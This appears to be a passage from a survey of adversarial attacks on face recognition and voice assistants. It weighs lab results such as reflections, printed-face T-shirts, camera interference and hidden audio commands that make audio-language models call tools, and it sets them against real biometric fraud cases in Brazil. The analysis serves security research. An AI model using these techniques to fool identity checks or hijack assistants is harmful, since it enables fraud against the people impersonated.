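At this threshold, all of ArcFace's false matches were to people who weren't in the picture, never to the reflected person. The attacker therefore couldn't have chosen whom to impersonate, even though ArcFace looks the most vulnerable when counted by videos. The 1% rate is also ten times the 0.1% that Frontex recommends for several uses, and a stricter threshold would probably stop more of the attacks.

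With buffalo_l, attempts again depended on each other. Each video supplied about 85 frames. If every frame had an independent 7.3% chance of a false match, nearly all the videos would contain one, but only 27% did. Evidently, some pairs of faces produced false matches in many frames and most pairs produced none.

With the reflection at full strength, three liveness detectors accepted 80% to 95% of frames as live. But they also accepted 90% to 95% of frames without any reflection, even though those frames showed photos on a laptop screen, which a liveness detector should reject. Adding the reflection lowered the acceptance rate for two of the three detectors. The experiment therefore shows that these detectors were poor at recognising a screen, but it gives little information about a working detector with a living person behind the glass.

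Four morph detectors missed 16% to 61% of the attack frames when set to raise false alarms on 3% of genuine ones. The team had trained these detectors for the study on digitally blended pictures, so their training included no optical mixtures. Fitzsimmons and Czajka report results for the three stages separately. If the outcomes were independent, about 1% to 4% of frames would get past all three with buffalo_l as the recogniser.

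They argue that tests with living people would not change their main conclusions. This is doubtful for systems that measure depth or infrared light, which they did not test. A tablet's reflection adds a visible picture, but the sensor would still measure the shape of the attacker's own face.

### Faces on T-shirts

In work by Ibsen and colleagues from April 2026, eight people wore 100 T-shirts printed with computer-generated faces, which produced 1,608 attack pictures in eight poses. The scenario is an attacker at an automatic border gate who opens a jacket to show the shirt and hides their own face.

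Three face detectors found the printed face in over 99% of pictures on average. They also found the wearer's real face in nearly every pose, even behind a face mask. Covering the face with both hands reduced detection of the real face to 8%, but a guard would notice the gesture. In an earlier study, about 99% of the printed faces matched when the attacker had the reference picture, for example from a stolen identity document.

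Conventional liveness detectors did only moderately well on the shirts. The best one missed about 12.5% of attacks when set to reject genuine users at the same rate. These detectors usually receive a picture cropped to the face, which removes the most obvious clue, the position of the face on the body.

Ibsen and colleagues instead used the whole picture. Their program finds the person and any faces, then measures how far the top of the lowest face is below the top of the person. In a picture 720 pixels high, a real face might begin 10 pixels below the top of the head, and a printed face 350 pixels below it. This measurement separated all the attacks from 152 genuine pictures of 19 people.

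The perfect result comes from one room with a plain wall and one person in view, and the check assumes that nobody else is in the picture. An attacker could also defeat the check by pulling the shirt up in front of their face, so the team suggests combining it with conventional detectors. Makeup would pass the position check because the face is where it should be.

### Interference with the camera

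In their July 2026 radio interference experiment, Fitzsimmons and Czajka produced the stripes with a small coil held within 3 centimetres of the phone. Like the Ghost Attack, the experiment involved no living faces. It tested only matching, so it doesn't show whether a liveness check would reject the striped pictures.

With the threshold set for a false match rate of 5%, VGG-Face accepted 96% of the people as someone else. But at that rate, an unaltered face compared with 49 strangers would produce at least one false match 92% of the time, if the comparisons are independent. At a rate of 0.1%, VGG-Face accepted 14% of the people as someone else, when about 5% would be expected by chance. The interference may therefore cause some false matches, but the lenient threshold could explain most of the 96%.

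The evidence is stronger for preventing a match. On a phone, an attacker who prevents a match normally still needs the passcode. Preventing a match would be more useful against a surveillance camera, but the attacker would have to get the coil very close to it.

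## Whether these attacks are a practical threat

The argument that hidden commands and adversarial makeup are a practical threat rests on five premises:

1. The attack works outside the laboratory.
2. It works without the target's parameters.
3. Nobody notices it in time to stop it.
4. It does harm despite the system's other checks.
5. It is worth choosing over simpler means.

A single attack has to satisfy all five premises, with some exceptions. An attacker alone in a house has nobody to hide from, and some services run models whose parameters anyone can download. The evidence for the premises comes mostly from different attacks. For example, AudioHijack made commercial models call tools, but only when the researchers supplied the recordings as files. Guetta and colleagues' makeup worked in a real corridor, but they did not report whether observers found it suspicious.

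### Outside the laboratory

The best evidence that audio attacks are a practical threat comes from tests on consumer products. In 2026, Xu, Wei and colleagues reported success over the air on Gemini, Alexa and Doubao, and some of Liu and colleagues' attacks worked on a commercial phone. The main reason for doubt is distance. In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues gave the average US room size as 11 by 16 feet, so a loudspeaker may be up to 6 metres from the device. None of the optimised attacks they listed had worked over the air beyond 2 metres.

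The survey also found that success with audio files does not carry over to playback through a loudspeaker, which still holds. Even with full access to an open recogniser, Protopopov's best recording in 2026 produced the exact target sentence in only 4 of 10 plays. This limitation applies less to Ling and colleagues' near-ultrasonic signals, which reached four metres, because they carry ordinary speech rather than a fragile perturbation.

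Guetta and colleagues' corridor trial supports the view that makeup can help people evade face recognition in practice, although the simpler face paint tested by Borsukiewicz and colleagues usually failed. The evidence for impersonating someone else comes mostly from edited photos and a few small trials.

### Without the parameters

The best-known objection in Abdullah and colleagues' survey is that optimised attacks on speech recognisers almost never transfer from one model to another. They blamed the graphics processors used for training, which introduce small random differences, so even identically trained copies of a model have slightly different boundaries between outputs. An attacker would have to predict that randomness. They therefore advised researchers to concentrate on attacks that had already worked without access to the model's parameters, such as those that distort speech into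 noise.

Later work has overturned the broad version of this claim. Wu and colleagues successfully attacked commercial assistants with few queries in 2023, as did Xu, Wei and colleagues in 2026. Both attacks make a song acoustically similar to a spoken command, so they depend less on the decision boundaries of any one network. The survey was also inconsistent, since its text described CommanderSong as the only optimised attack that had transferred, but its table listed *Devil's Whisper* as transferring too.

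A narrower version of the claim survives. AudioHijack, which optimises a particular model's reply, does not transfer well between model families.

The survey also said an attacker was unlikely to know everything about a commercial system, because companies guard their designs. But Microsoft and Mistral now offer services that run openly available models. Abdullah and colleagues had already warned that attacks may transfer from a public model to an adapted version. They suspected that CommanderSong worked on iFLYTEK's app because the company had adapted a public Kaldi model.

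*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compared the assumptions behind six kinds of attack with the answers of 271 people who work with AI in industry. It concluded that all six are relevant to real uses, but that researchers often give the attacker information that is rarely available.

Transfer between models is less of an obstacle for dodging face recognition, since Guetta and colleagues' makeup worked against a model other than the one they used to design it. An impersonator at a door learns little from a failed attempt, because the system doesn't reveal how close the score came to the match threshold.

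### Unnoticed by whom?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what realistic attackers need to hide. They criticised research on defences, in which well over fifty papers assumed that an attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly, and they looked for real situations that would impose these limits.

| What the attacker may supply | Example |
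|---|---|
| Only a change that people can't distinguish from the original | No compelling example found |
| Any change that preserves the content | A pirated boxing match that viewers can still enjoy |
| Anything that doesn't look or sound suspicious | A command in an advertisement, or a disguise worn past guards |
| Anything that delivers certain content | Spam email |
| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone |

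A less noticeable change can help the attacker deny the attack or repeat it for longer. But Gilmer and colleagues found no case in which a noticeable change would force the attacker to give up. This conclusion still holds for hidden commands and makeup, because people nearby rarely have the original song or the bare face for comparison.

One objection to the voice assistant scenario is that hiding a command makes sense only if someone is listening who might otherwise become suspicious, and if the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind a spoken confirmation has little reason to disguise the command.

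Audio-language models make both conditions more plausible than they were in 2018. A user may upload a song and hear only music, while the model sends an email without announcing it. Xu, Wei and colleagues designed their songs to sound normal instead of inaudible, the looser standard that Gilmer and colleagues recommended. Even so, 44.4% of their listeners did not judge the physical recordings to be benign.

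For face recognition, Gilmer and colleagues imagined a group of banned people trying to get one member past cameras and guards. The guards don't know the banned faces but insist that every visitor's face is visible. Ordinary-looking makeup suits this situation well, whereas a scarf or a printed patch would attract attention. There has been no trial with real guards. When an attacker impersonates someone, a guard may also compare the visitor with the photo the system matched, and eyeglass frames that fool only the software would then fail.

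### Harm despite other checks

An attacker often has to fool more than the model to get past a system. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that research on attacks has drifted away from practice, partly for this reason. In a 2023 presentation of the work, Apruzzese and colleagues gave Facebook's spam detection as an example. Its first layers block mass attacks, including repeated queries, and every layer combines machine learning with other techniques. A spammer has to get past all the layers and doesn't get an immediate answer, so they can't easily tell which change helped.

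Voice assistants also have layers of security, such as PINs for door locks. The best evidence of harm comes from AudioHijack's tool tests, but the team supplied those tools. A finished product might have stricter permissions, or it might ask the user fewer questions and have more access.

In face recognition, later checks offer the least protection against dodging. If a surveillance camera fails to recognize someone, the system raises no alarm, so no further check follows. At a phone or border gate, someone who isn't recognized has to enter a passcode or see an officer. An impersonator has to pass a liveness check, where makeup on a living face has an advantage over photos and masks, although depth sensors may limit what makeup can achieve.

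### The cost of simpler means

Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over, which is easier than computing a subtle sticker for it, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. They recommend asking of any attack whether a motivated person with the attacker's goal would choose it.

Apruzzese and colleagues make the same point in economic terms, arguing that an attacker takes the cheapest route to the goal. They reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. Most attack papers counted queries instead.

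The number of queries an attack needs is a poor measure of the effort behind it. In a contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The 1,500 queries used in *Devil's Whisper* also don't account for the work of skilled researchers, and neither do the 30 seconds that Wu and colleagues' program needs for a song.

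An attacker can command a smart speaker by talking to it when nobody is home, playing a cloned voice, or broadcasting an ordinary sentence, as Burger King did. For an audio-language model that also reads web pages and emails, written instructions are probably easier to produce than a computed sound. Hidden audio is most attractive to attackers when they can reach the system only through sound and people are listening, such as in an online meeting.

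Attackers have even more alternatives against face recognition. A printed photo unlocked most of the phones that Which? tested. Trend Micro's *Exploitable Flaws Found in Facial Recognition Devices* examines four access-control devices and describes how attackers could exploit flaws in the devices themselves. Gilmer and colleagues argue that someone who must also deceive a guard would do better with a high-quality prosthetic disguise. The best case for computed makeup is again dodging recognition at a checkpoint, where guards would object to a mask and the person can't avoid the camera.

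Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) conclude in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many attacks are either too unlikely to justify making the model itself resistant or better handled by a measure outside the model. They also identify cases where a resistant model is necessary. Requiring a PIN to unlock a door by voice is a measure outside the model, and it works equally well against commands hidden in songs and commands spoken normally. Surveillance cameras have no equivalent of the PIN, because the people they watch aren't asking for access.

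### A chain of probabilities

The following example shows how several fairly likely steps can produce an unlikely attack. Suppose that an attacker plays a hidden command near a smart speaker. The device is awake, or the recording wakes it, with a probability of 0.5. It recognises the command with a probability of 0.8, the action needs no confirmation with a probability of 0.5, and nobody notices with a probability of 0.55. The last figure is close to the share of listeners who took Xu, Wei and colleagues' songs for benign audio, and the other three are only illustrative. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with a probability of

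0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.11.

If the steps are not independent, the same four figures are compatible with any result from 0 to 0.5. For example, a device that asks aloud for confirmation also attracts attention. If nobody notices in 80% of the cases where the device doesn't ask and 30% of the cases where it does, the average is still 55%, but the result rises to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16. Dependence can also lower the result, because a device is more likely to be awake when people are at home using it. If nobody notices in only 30% of the cases where the device is awake, and the other steps are independent, the result falls to 0.06.

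A low success rate can still matter if one broadcast reaches many devices, because the expected number of successes is the rate multiplied by the number of devices.

| Change to the example | Success rate per device | Expected successes among a million devices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 110,000 |
| Recognition falls to 0.13, as in Wu and colleagues' test at one metre | 0.018 | 18,000 |
| Only 5% of devices act without confirmation | 0.011 | 11,000 |
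| Both | 0.0018 | 1,800 |

Even the outcome in the last row would be a serious incident if the command did real damage. But a broadcast is hard to keep secret. If there is a 55% chance that nobody in a given home notices, the chance that nobody notices in any of 20 homes is about 6 in a million. Once somebody complains, the company can block the recording, as Google apparently did with the Burger King advertisement. A broadcast therefore suits an attacker who wants immediate damage or publicity better than one who wants lasting access. The same command also has to be useful in every home, and paying for an advertisement leaves a record.

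This reply doesn't carry over to one person at one door. The broadcaster loses little in each home where the attack fails, but a person with an 11% chance of getting in has an 89% chance of being turned away in front of a camera. Suppose that a guard steps in after 30% of failures. Even with unlimited independent attempts, the chance of ever getting in is only

0.11 / (0.11 + 0.89 × 0.30) = 0.29.

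Someone trying to avoid recognition is less likely to succeed if they have to pass many cameras. If a disguise works at 90% of cameras and the results are independent, its wearer gets past ten cameras unrecognised only 35% of the time.

Remote identity checks are more like the broadcast, because a fraudster can try one account after another from a computer without facing a guard. Even a method that usually fails may therefore be profitable.

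### What fraudsters have done

The best-known case is a remote attack. MITRE (2023), the US non-profit that runs the public ATLAS database of attacks on AI systems, reports losses of over $77 million from an "adversarial attack" on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system. *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, an entry in the public AVID database, adds that two people in China began the scheme in 2018, set up a shell company and sent invoices through the tax system.

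AVID classifies the case as an adversarial example. However, according to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS record, the attackers supplied a generated video through a virtual camera app. The attack was digital, and a convincing video of the victim needs no optimised perturbation. Counting database entries labelled "adversarial" would therefore exaggerate how often criminals use the techniques that researchers study.

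ATLAS also contains demonstrations. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes a physical attack that MITRE's own team carried out on a commercial face identification service as an exercise. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports on another ATLAS case, in which employees of the biometrics company iProov used face-swap tools and a virtual camera to pass a remote identity check in a test environment.

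On 13 May 2025, Brazilian police launched Operation "Face Off" against a group that had taken over accounts on gov.br, the federal government's portal for public services. *Fraudes no Gov.br são mais uma crise para o governo Lula* (Cavalcante, 2025) reports five arrest warrants and 16 search warrants across several states. The police said the group had simulated other people's facial features, a description that could fit either a mask or a video.

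Souza Júnior (2025), in *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*, puts the number of compromised accounts at about 3,000 and lists deepfakes, simulated videos and highly realistic masks as methods used. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025) reports that artificial blinking, smiling and head movements got past the liveness check, and that the fraudsters took out loans in the victims' names. The fraudsters therefore seem to have used both digital feeds and physical masks, but neither source gives the number of accounts compromised by each method.

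Other Brazilian cases involve similarly direct methods:

- **Generated faces:** OECD's *Brazilian Police Dismantle AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Ring* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes a group that used deepfakes to pass telecom companies' checks and take over phone lines. Diário do Nordeste's *Conheça golpe com 'deepfake' que burla biometria facial e abre contas falsas* (2026) describes fraudsters who opened bank accounts with deepfakes made from victims' photos and data. These were probably digital feeds.
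- **Ordinary photos:** Pesquisa FAPESP reports that fraudsters used photos of other people to obtain loans through banking apps. One investigation in the state of Santa Catarina found about 50 affected people and companies.
- **Lookalikes:** DOL's *Golpe do sósia usa reconhecimento facial para tentar assumir identidade de vítimas* (2026) describes criminals who use face comparison tools to find people who resemble each other, then try to pass one off as the other. According to OECD's *Criminals Use AI Facial Comparison to Commit Identity Fraud in Brazil* (2026), the credit bureau Serasa Experian identified the scheme.

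The lookalike scheme relies on the recogniser's measure of similarity, as computed makeup does, but searches for a suitable face instead of altering one. RedeTV!'s *Golpe do 'falso brinde'* (2026) reports a "false gift" scam that used face biometrics and led to at least four unauthorised vehicle loans. This scam is harder to classify because its name suggests that victims may have posed for the camera themselves. If so, the recogniser made no mistake.

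Deepfakes, photos, masks and lookalikes can all fool face recognition without an optimised perturbation. These cases come from two countries and all concern faces, so they don't show how common such fraud is elsewhere or whether criminals have used hidden audio. The Burger King advertisement was a real incident involving sound, but it used an ordinary, audible voice.

### What an absence of reports can show

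Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or a gradient calculation. In their presentation, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks on network intrusion detection systems, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it doesn't extend their search to 2026.

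This finding concerns what criminals do, so a documented crime could overturn it, but new laboratory attacks can't. In *MITRE ATLAS*, a September 2025 talk, Liaghati (2025) presented recent malicious attacks on AI. The examples in the talk's description are attacks on the systems that host models and on generative AI.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined material from real attackers, which is better evidence than a lack of news. A security company gave them data on about 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector had been uncertain about in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the others, the team found tricks that phishers have used for decades. The sample could have missed the most successful attacks, because a page altered so that the detector confidently accepted it would not be among the uncertain ones.

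A lack of public reports is weak evidence that attacks are rare if victims and investigators seldom recognise and report them. If each successful attack independently has a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that 100 attacks produce no report is about 0.003%. If each has only a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance of no report rises to about 37%.

Very few of these attacks might be reported. After a hidden voice command, the device's log may contain a normal request, and the owner may blame a child or the television. After a successful dodging attack on face recognition, the log contains no match. Small losses can also keep a crime out of the statistics. In a Brazilian deepfake scam recorded by the AI Incident Database, victims lost small amounts and often did not report them, which investigators called "statistical immunity".

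A lack of reports is good evidence against frequent attacks with large, visible losses, because banks and police investigate those and often learn how the fraud worked. It is weak evidence against a few careful attacks on chosen people, and almost no evidence about how many people have walked past a watchlist camera in adversarial makeup. Companies could check for hidden audio commands more directly by examining stored audio from commands that customers say they never gave.
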